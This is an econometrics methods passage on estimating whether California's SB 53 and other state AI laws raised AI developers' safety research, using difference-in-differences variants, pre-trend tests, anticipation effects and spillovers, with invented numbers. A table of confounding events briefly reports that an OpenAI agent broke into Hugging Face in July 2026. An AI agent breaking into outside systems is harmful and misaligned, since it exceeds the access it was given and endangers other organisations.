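*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows when a researcher can ignore this problem. Parallel trends holds on every scale only if, without the policy, the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That is true if the policy was as good as randomly assigned, or if neither group would have changed at all without it. It can also hold for a mixture of these two cases. In one of the paper's examples, half the workers are young and their pay changes over time in the same way in both groups, while the other half are older and their pay differs between the groups but stays constant. AI laws don't resemble any of these cases, because they pick out the largest developers in a fast-growing field.

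Roth and Sant'Anna also propose a test that can reveal when parallel trends depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose 9 of the 15 comparison developers published no safety papers before the law and only 3 published none afterwards, a fall from 60 to 20 percent. If 1 of the 5 covered developers published none before, the same 40-point fall would take the covered group from 20 percent to minus 20. A share can't be negative, so parallel trends can't hold on every scale. When they ran the test on American minimum wages with 2007 as the starting year, the calculation implied a negative number of workers earning roughly 5 to 7 dollars an hour. With 2010 as the starting year, they found no such contradiction.

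Measuring output in number of papers, which economists call *levels*, makes sense if whatever drives the field would add the same number of papers at every developer, large or small. Using the logarithm of that number makes sense if growth is proportional and every count is above zero. But many developers publish no safety papers in some periods, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers often add 1 to every count to get around this, but then a developer that goes from 0 papers to 1 counts as having grown as much as one that goes from 10 to 21.

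A Poisson model also assumes proportional growth but can handle zeros. It treats the average count as a developer's usual level, multiplied by a growth factor common to everyone and by the effect of the law:

$$E[Y_{i,t}] = \exp(\alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \, D_i \times Post_t)$$

With the four invented averages, $\exp(\beta)$ is the covered group's growth divided by the comparison group's:

$$\frac{18/12}{6/4} = 1$$

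The estimated effect is again zero. If covered developers had reached 21 papers, the ratio would be about 1.17, an effect of 17 percent or 3 papers, whereas subtraction would give 7 papers. The counts don't need to follow a Poisson distribution as long as the formula for the average is right, but the usual standard errors need correcting if they don't. A developer with no papers in any period drops out of the calculation, which would remove Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek from a study based on the institute's list.

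A Poisson model is probably the better main specification for counts of papers in a field growing this fast. The researcher should report the estimate in levels beside it, and should commit to this plan before seeing any data from after the law. Choosing comparison developers whose output starts near the covered group's also helps, because if both groups start at 12 papers, the comparison gives the same answer in papers and in percent.

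### Comparing topics as well as companies

A *triple difference* compares topics within the covered companies, then subtracts the same comparison at developers the law does not bind. The researcher sorts safety papers into those on SB 53's catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control ("listed topics"), and those on other safety topics. Suppose the invented totals divide like this:

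| | Bill pending | Law applies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers, listed topics | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Covered developers, other topics | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Comparison developers, listed topics | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Comparison developers, other topics | 3 | 4 | +1 |

$$(4 - 2) - (1 - 1) = 2$$

On other topics, covered developers gained 1 paper more than comparison developers. If a hiring boom at the covered companies caused that, it presumably also raised their output on listed topics. The triple difference subtracts that 1 paper, which leaves an estimate of 2 extra papers on listed topics.

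Olden and Møen (2022) show that triple differences needs only one parallel-trends assumption, even though it subtracts one difference-in-differences estimate from another. Both estimates may be biased, provided the bias is the same in each. In *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) found that this subtraction can give badly biased results when the estimates are adjusted for developers' characteristics, such as size. They provide estimators that avoid this problem.

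The choice of comparison topics also matters. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as the risks in the American laws, so research on manipulation or bias falls under the European rules but not SB 53. Research on false answers is a safer comparison. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could help with loss of control or with ordinary reliability, so the researcher might leave it out.

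A larger danger is that companies move staff between topics. Suppose the law led to no additional research, and the covered developers would have added 3 papers on listed topics and 3 on others without it. To satisfy the law, they reassign enough people to turn one paper on false answers into one on biological risk. The changes become +4 and +2, exactly as in the table, and the triple difference comes to 2 even though total safety output is the same. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, derive the general formula, which for this study would be

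$$\text{triple difference} = \text{effect on listed topics} - \text{effect on other topics}$$

$$1 - (-1) = 2$$

If new safety staff help colleagues who work on other topics, the estimate is too low. De Nicolò and colleagues found this pattern in a special economic zone in southern Italy. The zone raised employment by about 6.8 percent at the firms it targeted and by 3.8 percent at firms in other sectors, so the usual triple difference understated the effect on targeted firms.

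They propose adding another group that the policy affects neither directly nor indirectly. For an AI lab, that would be research the law does not mention, done by different staff, perhaps Google DeepMind's work on weather forecasting. But the further a subject is from safety, the less reason we have to expect it to grow at the same pace as safety research. A simpler safeguard is to report total safety output beside the triple difference, since moving people between safety topics leaves the total roughly unchanged.

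Splitting papers by topic also makes the counts very small. In proportional terms, the numbers in the table imply that the law *reduced* research on listed topics by 7 percent:

$$\frac{(9/5) \div (9/7)}{(2/1) \div (4/3)} \approx 0.93$$

If comparison developers had published 2 papers on listed topics before the law instead of 1, the same calculation would give an 87 percent increase.

### Weighting the comparison developers

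Ordinary difference-in-differences gives each of the 15 comparison developers the same weight, 1/15. *Synthetic control* uses a weighted average instead, with weights that make it follow the covered group's past output as closely as possible. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) gives the formula, in which $\omega_i$ is the weight on comparison developer $i$:

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{t \text{ before the law}} \Big( \sum_i \omega_i Y_{i,t} - \bar{Y}_{\text{covered},t} \Big)^2 \quad \text{with } \omega_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

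Any gap that opens between the covered group and this weighted average after the law is the estimated effect.

This method suits the largest developers poorly because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. If no comparison developer publishes more than 9 papers a quarter, no weighted average of them can reach the covered group's 12. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) suggests that when the treated unit is at the extreme, it may help to let the weights be negative or add up to something other than one. *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (2016) also allows a permanent gap between the groups. Choosing between these changes is again a choice between comparing growth in percent and in papers, and it matters a great deal in the invented example. Weights that add up to 3 turn the comparison group's 4 and 6 papers into 12 and 18,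 which leaves no effect. A permanent gap of 8 turns them into 12 and 14, which leaves an effect of 4.

*Synthetic difference-in-differences* still allows a permanent gap between the two groups, but gives more weight to comparison developers whose earlier trend resembled the covered group's. It also gives more weight to the periods before the law that most resemble the period after it. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) lists the weights that different methods give to other states in a study of California's tobacco-control programme. Ordinary difference-in-differences gives each state about 0.03. Synthetic control gives Montana 0.14 and New Hampshire 0.03, while synthetic difference-in-differences gives them 0.04 and 0.10.

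The method gives more weight to periods close to the start of treatment, according to *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), which uses it to study GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. For SB 53, those periods would be the months of 2025 when companies already knew about the bill, so a researcher should choose the weights using data up to the end of 2024. But half-yearly counts from 2021 to 2024 provide only eight numbers to match, and with 15 weights to choose, some combination may fit them by chance.

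### When later laws bind the same companies

When laws start at different dates, newer estimators avoid the errors of the standard regression by never using developers that a law already binds as a comparison group. Roth and colleagues describe one by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which estimates a separate effect for each group of developers and each period. For developers that a law first binds in period $g$, the effect in period $t$ is

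$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{first bound in } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not yet bound at } t]$$

An alternative, *imputation*, estimates developer and period effects from only the observations where no law applied, then uses them to predict what covered developers would have published without a law.

These methods would be useful if California passed AB 1, since the developers it would newly cover could serve as a comparison group until its duties began. The methods add little for New York and Illinois, whose laws mostly bind the same companies as SB 53. When the invented example continues into 2027, covered developers reach 21 papers and comparison developers 7:

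$$(21 - 12) - (7 - 4) = 6$$

This is the combined effect of all three state laws. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (2020) explains how to isolate a second policy's effect when some units receive that policy later than others or not at all. Using its method here would require large developers that came under California's law but not New York's or Illinois's, and there may be none. If there are none, the researcher has to assume how SB 53's effect would have developed alone. If it would have grown from 4 papers to 5, the newer laws added the remaining 1.

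Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that when starting dates vary, pooling all the groups without a law can bias a triple difference, because the mix of affected and unaffected members may differ from group to group. In their simulation, the true effect was 10, but the pooled estimate was negative every time. They got the right answer by using one later-starting group at a time as the comparison and then combining the results.

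### What a test of earlier trends can miss

Researchers usually defend a comparison group by showing that it moved in parallel with the covered group before the policy. They plot the gap between the groups over time and test whether its changes differ from zero. In the invented example, the gap grew from 6 papers before the bill to 8 while the bill was pending. If the standard error of that change is 1.5 papers, only a change larger than about 2.9 papers would be statistically significant. The increase of 2 papers would not be significant, but if it continued, it would account for half of the estimated effect.

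*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined this problem in 12 articles from leading economics journals by calculating how steep a trend the usual test would miss half the time. In the worst case, a trend that steep created a bias larger than the article's estimated effect, and a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time. The reason is easiest to see with one period before the policy, one after, equal noise in both and a steady trend, which distorts the estimate after the policy as much as the test before it. If the test detects the trend half the time, the study therefore also finds a false effect half the time, ten times as often as it should.

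Keeping only studies that pass the test can make the bias worse, because the test and the estimate both use the last period before the law as their baseline. Suppose covered developers happen to publish 1 paper fewer than usual in that period, so the gap is 7 instead of 8. The gap then appears to have grown by 1 paper before the law instead of 2, so the study is more likely to pass, but the estimate rises from 12 − 8 = 4 to 12 − 7 = 5. Chance errors like this are more common in studies that pass than in studies that fail. In Roth's calculations, this selection could double the bias in the first period after a policy.

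More data would make the trend test more reliable, but not reliable enough. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), tests on 1,000 units still missed a small but steady trend 37 percent of the time, and a study of AI developers might have 20 units. Even a perfect test could mislead, because two groups can have identical trends before a policy and different ones afterwards for reasons unrelated to it. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that this can happen when each period's outcome depends on the one before. Research output plausibly has this dependence, since last year's results shape this year's projects and hiring.

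*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) provides alternative tests that require the researcher to show that any difference in trends before the regulation was negligibly small. With these tests, noisy data make a study less likely to pass, rather than more likely. A study with five covered developers would probably fail, because its data from before the regulation could not rule out a meaningful difference.

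### From one estimate to a range

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, don't ask whether the trends were parallel. They use the earlier difference in trends to limit how wrong the estimate could be. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the covered group would have outgrown the comparison group without the law. They assume that $\delta$ after the law is at most $M$ times its largest value before it:

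$$|\delta_{\text{after}}| \le M \times \max |\delta_{\text{before}}|$$

In the invented example, the covered group gained 2 papers on the comparison group before the law applied. Allowing an equal violation afterwards means setting $M = 1$, which Rambachan and Roth consider a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the policy as after it:

$$4 - 2 \le \text{effect} \le 4 + 2$$

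The single estimate of 4 becomes a range of 2 to 6. With $M = 2$ the range is 0 to 8, so the conclusion that the law raised safety output holds unless the groups would have diverged at least twice as fast after the law as before it. These ranges leave out the random noise in the counts. The free software package *HonestDiD* calculates wider intervals that include it.

The researcher can instead assume that trends change gradually. If the covered group's early gain of 2 papers would have continued without the law, give or take 1, the effect is between 1 and 3. This version suits slow changes, such as a steady expansion of research staff, while the version with $M$ suits sudden shocks. Neither version is right if the covered group made its early gain because it was preparing for the law.

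The range, like the estimate, depends on whether the effect is measured in papers or in percent. While the bill was pending, covered developers' output grew by 20 percent and comparison developers' output didn't grow. If parallel trends could be violated by as much in either direction afterwards, the law's proportional effect lies between −17 and +20 percent. The data therefore don't establish the sign of the effect in percent, although the effect is positive throughout the range in papers.

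### Events that hit the covered developers hardest

Comparing trends before the law took effect cannot reveal a shock that comes afterward. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release, then set up a voluntary framework instead in June, the same month the government blocked access to Mythos and another model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens. These events could have led the largest labs to do more cybersecurity research even without SB 53. Ending the study in March 2026 would avoid this problem, but many of the papers from those first three months must have been under way before the law applied.

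The table lists this and other events that could distort a study of SB 53.

| Event | Research it probably affected most | Design that would help | Design that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties begin, August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Safety work at developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Comparison developers between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Universities or small developers as the comparison |
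| Restricted release of Mythos and the federal response, April to June 2026 | Cybersecurity at Anthropic and its closest rivals | Leaving out cybersecurity papers | Triple difference that includes them |
| Federal testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Leaving out joint or commissioned tests | Triple difference |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security and control at OpenAI | Leaving out OpenAI | Triple difference, synthetic control |
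| Resignations over safety, 2026 | All safety topics at the labs that lost staff | Triple difference, if all topics lost equally | Any simple comparison with other developers |

A triple difference removes whatever changes all of a company's safety research by the same amount. It can't remove the effects of Mythos or the Hugging Face hack, because both concern risks that SB 53 lists. The researcher could estimate the effect on biological risk alone, though there may be too few papers on it to detect an effect. Synthetic control matches the covered group's past, so it can't remove the effect of a later shock that hits only that group. Estimators for staggered laws would help if another group of developers came under the same rules at a time with fewer such shocks, which AB 1 might make possible.

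If an event affected mainly one company, the researcher can repeat the calculation without that company. In the invented example, one of the five covered developers published 5 extra papers a quarter because of an incident. If the five are otherwise alike, leaving that developer out lowers the estimate from 4 to 3. Excluding a real lab can remove much of the data. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted 39 safety publications at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and 29 of them came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

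When no design can remove the effects of an event, Rambachan and Roth suggest using what is known about the direction of those effects. If the events of 2026 on balance raised covered developers' safety output relative to everyone else's, the estimate of 4 is too high, and the range of 2 to 6 narrows to between 2 and 4. The resignations make a relative increase hard to assume, because they probably reduced research at some of the same labs where the incidents increased it.

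## Effects that begin before a law applies

Developers had almost nine months to read SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it, and another three before its duties began. Any safety research they started in that time because of the bill is part of the law's effect, but a study that uses those months as its baseline subtracts that research from its estimate.

### The plan and the duties

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) argue in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that the usual no-anticipation assumption, taken literally, only rules out effects that come before their causes. Researchers worry instead that people may act on the plan to introduce a policy. For example, insurers in Pennsylvania seem to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's Medicaid expansion, because the state had already applied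 for it.

Piccininni and colleagues therefore separate the decision to introduce a policy from the policy itself. Let $P = 1$ if a government decides to introduce a law and $P = 0$ if it doesn't. The anticipation effect $\psi$ is the change that the decision causes in covered developers' output before the duties apply:

$$\psi = E[Y_1(P=1) - Y_1(P=0) \mid \text{covered}]$$

Suppose that both groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had decided to regulate, that the decision always leads to the law, and that once the duties apply, the decision has no further effect of its own. Difference-in-differences then gives

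$$\text{estimate} = ATT - \psi$$

If firms start work early, $\psi$ is positive and the estimate is too low. If they hold work back, $\psi$ is negative and the estimate is too high. In the invented example, suppose each covered developer finished 13 papers while the bill was pending but published only 12, keeping one back until it could show compliance. The starting point should then be 13, so without the law each developer would have reached 15, and the effect on publications is 18 − 15 = 3. One of those 3 is the delayed paper, so the law prompted only 2 new papers, half the estimate of 4. A researcher can guard against this by adding up output over both periods, because moving a paper from one to the other doesn't change the total.

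Other industries have responded to planned laws by doing the opposite of what lawmakers intended. *Green expectations*, a study of coal markets, found that coal futures rose when the US Senate's 2010 climate effort collapsed, apparently because firms began storing more coal. Before the collapse, the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

The distinction between plan and policy also affects what a study estimates. Piccininni and colleagues imagine authorities who decide to seize defective cars but need two days to find them. Drivers hear the news and stop using the cars at once. In their numerical example, the decision cuts expected accidents on the second day from 12 to 8, while the seizure has no effect because the cars are already off the road. A difference-in-differences study of the seizure would correctly estimate an effect of zero. Similarly,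 if developers did all their extra research between SB 53's signing and the date its duties began, the start of those duties would have no effect, even though the law had increased research. Someone deciding whether to pass such a law would want to know the effect of the decision.

For AI laws, that decision is hard to date. Newsom's signature in September 2025 fits the definition best, because the duties followed automatically. But developers could have responded to the bill from January, when it might still have failed, as SB 1047 had. A study that dates treatment from the signature still needs a baseline from before developers took the bill seriously.

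### Two explanations for the early gain

In the invented example, covered developers gained 2 papers on the comparison group while the bill was pending. If that was a separate trend that continued, the law's effect is 2. If it was a response to the bill, the right starting point is the period before the bill:

$$(18 - 10) - (6 - 4) = 6$$

In that case the bill also produced 2 extra papers a quarter while it was pending, which belong in the law's total effect.

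Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, faced the same choice with real data. They studied American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant. The caps reduce what a doctor can lose in a malpractice suit and so might attract doctors. The number of doctors in high-risk specialties did rise, but it began rising years before the caps. In their preferred specification, they estimated that the caps increased the supply of doctors by 1.1 percent if they ignored the early rise, and by 1.5 to 2.6 percent if they counted it as anticipation.

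They offer several kinds of evidence for anticipation:

- The caps had little to do with doctors. Publicity about other lawsuits prompted them, including one by a woman burned by McDonald's coffee, and doctors' lobbyists concentrated on other reforms.
- If states had adopted caps because they were losing doctors, supply should have been falling beforehand, but it was rising.
- The rise stopped after the caps arrived. A separate cause, such as a state being friendly to business, would probably have kept pushing supply up.
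- Doctors could see the reform coming. Pennsylvania's two largest newspapers published 84 articles mentioning tort reform in the four years before the state's cap.
- Doctors had a reason to act early, because moving a practice is expensive and a new doctor wants to settle where the law will be favourable for years.

Malani and Reif admit that none of this sharply separates anticipation from other explanations. Their larger estimates also depend on how they correct for unobserved expectations. When they used past rather than future numbers of doctors for the correction, the early effects shrank to almost nothing.

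The last two kinds of evidence carry over easily to AI. Developers followed the bills closely enough to lobby on them, and recruiting researchers takes months. The first does not, because California's legislators, with help from the companies, were regulating the practices that a study would measure. A rising trend before the law applies is also weaker evidence of anticipation than it was for doctors, since legislators may have written existing safety work into law because it was growing.

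After the law starts, a burst of growth caused by preparation should level off, while a separate trend should continue. In the invented example, covered developers gained another 2 papers on the comparison group in 2027, which is consistent with a steady trend, but new duties in New York and Illinois could have caused the same gain.

Research topics and job advertisements could provide better evidence. A response to SB 53 should be concentrated in research on the risks the law lists, whereas a general hiring boom should also raise other safety research. If advertisements for research posts mention the bill's requirements, they would link the hiring to the law more directly. Companies with revenue between 100 and 500 million dollars could provide another test, because amendments in 2025 removed the heavier duties they had been facing. If they had been preparing for those duties, their safety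 hiring should have slowed after the change, though there may be too few such companies to tell.

### What developers did before the laws

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which included giving priority to research on societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy (Jones Day, 2023). SB 53 contains no such commitment to research. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* describes the White House commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

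Anthropic published the first detailed safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate and reduce severe risks from their models. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

California's legislature was considering SB 1047 at the time. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic helped to obtain amendments that would punish a company only if its model harmed the public. Anthropic neither endorsed nor opposed the final bill, but told Governor Newsom that the state should have some framework for AI. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but the European Union was still drafting its code of practice, and SB 53 followed in January 2025.

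METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, and still counted twelve in its December 2025 edition, although some had revised their documents. SB 53 passed the legislature and became law between the two counts.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. The company said much of the content developed from practices it had followed for years, and it kept its older scaling policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law. The new framework can be counted as paperwork produced in response to SB 53, but it gives little evidence about whether Anthropic did any new research.

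### Did the laws follow the practice, or the practice the laws?

Legislators may have written into law what leading developers already did. In that case, the early growth in safety work would have happened anyway, and a study should not credit it to the law. But developers may instead have adopted these practices because they expected regulation and hoped to shape it or make it unnecessary. A study that leaves out the early growth would then miss part of what regulation achieved.

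There is good evidence that the laws followed existing practice. After the veto, Newsom's expert group prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which SB 53 set out to implement. The report notes that many companies had already published frameworks with thresholds for action. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's later edition define dangerous levels of capability, and both the EU code and SB 53 have provisions on developers' use of such thresholds.

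SB 53 also moved closer to existing practice as it went through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. The bill set no particular standard for managing risk, and a developer could meet the transparency report requirement with the kind of system card that several companies already published.

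Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law. Covered developers therefore partly chose the size of their own compliance gaps. If a difference-in-differences study finds a small effect, the reason might be that they had removed the requirements that would have changed their behaviour, rather than that mandates don't work.

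The evidence that developers were responding to expected laws is mostly timing and the companies' own statements. The White House commitments show that companies were already planning for regulation two months before Anthropic published its first framework, so that framework could have been a response to expected laws even though it came five months before SB 1047 was introduced. Another nine companies published frameworks between the Seoul summit and March 2025, while California debated SB 1047 and the EU drafted its code. The Seoul promise could also explain those nine frameworks, and some of the companies, such as Cohere and the start-up Magic, had less reason than Google or Meta to expect the heaviest duties.

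Developers' behavior after the rules were settled is also relevant. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that all four companies had weakened or removed earlier promises to pause at specified danger levels. That is what one would expect if the companies had made the promises to head off stricter laws, since SB 53 doesn't require a promise to pause, but competition between the companies could also have led them to retreat.

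The first account seems better supported for the three leading labs' frameworks, while the threat of regulation may have mattered more to companies that published later. Neither conclusion is much evidence about research. On the institute's list, safety publications by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rose from 22 in 2023 to 39 in 2024, the year of the Seoul summit and SB 1047, then stayed at 39 in 2025, when SB 53 was pending. The increase could have been an early response to regulation, but AI research was also expanding for many other reasons.

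### The veto as a test

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 can help separate the two explanations. If covered developers were expanding safety research because they expected that law, the expansion should have slowed after the veto, relative to other developers. If it continued unchanged, it probably had another cause.

Economists have used failed climate bills to study effects that begin before a law applies. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compares oil futures prices with daily prediction-market odds that Congress would pass the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009 and 2010. Oil futures prices fell on days when the bill's chances improved. Because the odds moved daily, the researchers could use many small, unexpected changes in the bill's chances instead of relying on its final failure.

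Developers had largely expected Newsom's veto of SB 1047 before he announced it. On *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, traders at one point before the decision gave a 77 percent chance of a veto, a 17 percent chance of a signature, and a 6 percent chance of the bill becoming law without one. The veto therefore lowered the estimated chance of the bill becoming law by only 23 percentage points.

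Suppose, as an invented case, that developers certain of a coming law would publish 2 extra papers a quarter in preparation, and that their response is proportional to the law's chances. At 23 percent they would publish

$$0.23 \times 2 = 0.46$$

extra papers. The most that the veto could remove is about half a paper per developer per quarter, which a study of five companies would almost certainly miss. The odds had also moved earlier. An online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, dates from a time when forecasters gave the veto only about an even chance. A researcher who used only the day of the veto would miss the information that arrived before it.

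The veto also did not end the threat of regulation. Newsom objected to this particular bill, but in the message reproduced by the California Assembly he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California would not abandon its responsibility. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a milder law was coming and continued to prepare, so steady research output after the veto would not rule out anticipation.

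Research also responds more slowly than oil prices. Most papers published in late 2024 came from projects that began before the veto, so a response would appear sooner in hiring, transfers between teams or use of computing power. If safety hiring slowed after the veto at the companies SB 1047 would have covered, and slowed more than at other companies, that would be useful evidence that they had been preparing for the bill.

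### Remedies and their costs

The table gives the result of each common remedy in the invented example.

| Remedy | Estimated effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the period before the bill as the starting point | 6 | Any separate trend has longer to distort the estimate |
| Leave out the period while the bill is pending | 6 | The same, and the study says nothing about early responses |
| Estimate an effect for each period | 2 while the bill is pending, 6 once the law applies | Each number is noisier |
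| Treat the early gain as a trend and subtract it | 2 | Real preparation for the law disappears from the estimate |

An earlier starting point removes the bias from anticipation but increases the bias from a separate trend. If covered developers gain 2 papers a period for unrelated reasons, the trend accounts for 2 papers of the original estimate of 4, but 4 papers of the estimate of 6 from the earlier starting point. *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences* (Sant'Anna, 2025) notes that allowing for anticipation requires parallel trends to hold in some earlier periods as well. If there is both anticipation and a separate trend, neither may be visible in the data.

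It is also unclear how early the baseline year should be. The end of 2024 comes before SB 53 but after most of the fight over SB 1047. For the four labs on the Future of Life Institute's list, using 2024 instead of 2025 does not change the baseline, because both years have 39 publications. Using 2023 lowers it by 17 publications a year, or about one per company per quarter. The main decision is therefore whether to count the growth in 2024 as a response to regulation. Even 2023 includes some anticipation of regulation, since the White House commitments date from that July.

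Leaving out the pending period is simpler, because the researcher doesn't have to decide how early each company responded. But for SB 53 it means discarding all of 2025, when the clearest evidence of preparation should appear. Because the law has been in force for less than a year, this removes much of the useful data.

To estimate an effect for each period, the researcher adds a term for the pending bill, which economists call a *lead*, to the standard regression:

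$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta_1 (D_i \times Pending_t) + \beta_2 (D_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

With the period before the bill as the baseline, $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 6. Further leads could separate the months before the signature from those after it and show whether the response grew as the law became more certain. They would not show whether the law or a separate trend caused the response, since either produces a positive $\beta_1$.

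Estimating leads also takes a lot of data. When Malani and Reif included four of them, the estimated early effects were only 0.2 to 0.5 percent and none was statistically significant. With fewer than four years of data on each side of the reform, the later effect was no longer significant either. Their study had doctors in many specialties and states, while a study of SB 53 might have five covered developers. Such a study can probably support at most one lead, covering the whole pending period.

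A researcher should report the estimates of 2, 4 and 6 together with the assumption behind each. Evidence from hiring or research topics may justify giving one estimate more weight. Choosing the starting point after seeing the results would let the researcher pick almost any conclusion.

### Laws that developers expect to lose

Expectations continue to matter after a law applies. Malani and Reif divide a policy's later effect into a response to the present rule and a response to the expectation that the rule will last. If developers think there is a probability $q$ that a law will survive, a simplified version of their formula is

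$$\text{effect} = \text{response to present duties} + q \times \text{response to lasting duties}$$

Suppose that a law certain to last would add 4 papers a quarter. One comes from tests that developers need immediately, and the other 3 come from new teams that are worth hiring only if the law survives. If developers give the law a 50 percent chance, the effect is

$$1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$$

A study that found 2.5 could be entirely right about this law and still understate what a secure mandate would do.

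State AI laws face this uncertainty, since the December 2025 executive order against them came only weeks before SB 53's duties began. Members of Congress have also kept introducing bills to override state AI rules, though the law firm Steptoe considered them unlikely to pass. For as long as developers have been subject to SB 53, federal action could therefore have ended it.

Developers must still comply with the law despite this threat. In July 2026, *California's SB 53* (National Law Review, 2026) described the duties as in effect and advised companies to start building the internal governance the law requires. Developers probably met deadlines for reports and frameworks whether or not they expected the law to last. Long research projects are easier to postpone, so uncertainty about the law should reduce research more than paperwork.

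Expected federal action could also lead a developer to do more visible safety work, either to persuade Congress that state laws are unnecessary or to influence the federal rules that replace them. A company that expects a national law with similar duties also has little reason to dismiss its safety team when a state law might be overridden.

A court ruling on SB 53 would be a better test than the veto of SB 1047, because it would concern duties already in force. If a court unexpectedly suspended the law, researchers could check whether covered developers cut safety hiring relative to the comparison group. The EU's duties would remain, so the test would measure only the added effect of California's duties.

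## Effects on developers the law does not reach

In the invented example, the comparison developers went from 4 safety papers a quarter to 6 when the law took effect. The estimate of 4 extra papers at each covered developer assumes that this increase would have happened without the law. That assumption fails if the law, which binds five companies, also affects how many safety papers the other fifteen publish.

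### What the estimate measures when there are spillovers

Let $\tau_1$ be the law's average effect on covered developers and $\tau_0$ its average effect on comparison developers, which is the spillover. Let $g$ be the change that both groups would have made in a world without the law. Covered developers then change by $g + \tau_1$ and comparison developers by $g + \tau_0$, so

$$\text{estimate} = (g + \tau_1) - (g + \tau_0) = \tau_1 - \tau_0$$

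Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove that the estimate equals the law's effect on the developers it covers minus its effect on those it doesn't, without assuming anything about how spillovers spread. The estimate doesn't reveal either effect separately. An estimate of zero could mean that the law did nothing, or that it changed both groups equally.

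Suppose that 1 of the comparison developers' 2 extra papers came from the law. Without it they would have gone from 4 papers to 5, and covered developers from 12 to 13. Covered developers published 18, so the law added 5 papers at each of them, not 4. Across all 20 developers it added

$$5 \times 5 + 15 \times 1 = 40$$

papers a quarter. A researcher who ignored the spillover would report 5 × 4 = 20, half the true total. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, argue that the average over the whole population is the most relevant number for policy. Here it is 40/20, or 2 papers per developer.

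The spillover could also be negative. Suppose covered developers hired safety researchers away from the others, and each comparison developer published 1 paper fewer as a result. Without the law, comparison developers would have gone from 4 to 7 and covered developers from 12 to 15. The effect on covered developers is then 3, and the total is

$$5 \times 3 + 15 \times (-1) = 0$$

The law has moved 15 papers a quarter from one group to the other without adding any. In general, the law adds $20 + 20\tau_0$ papers in total, so the same data are consistent with a law that added 40 papers, 20 or none.

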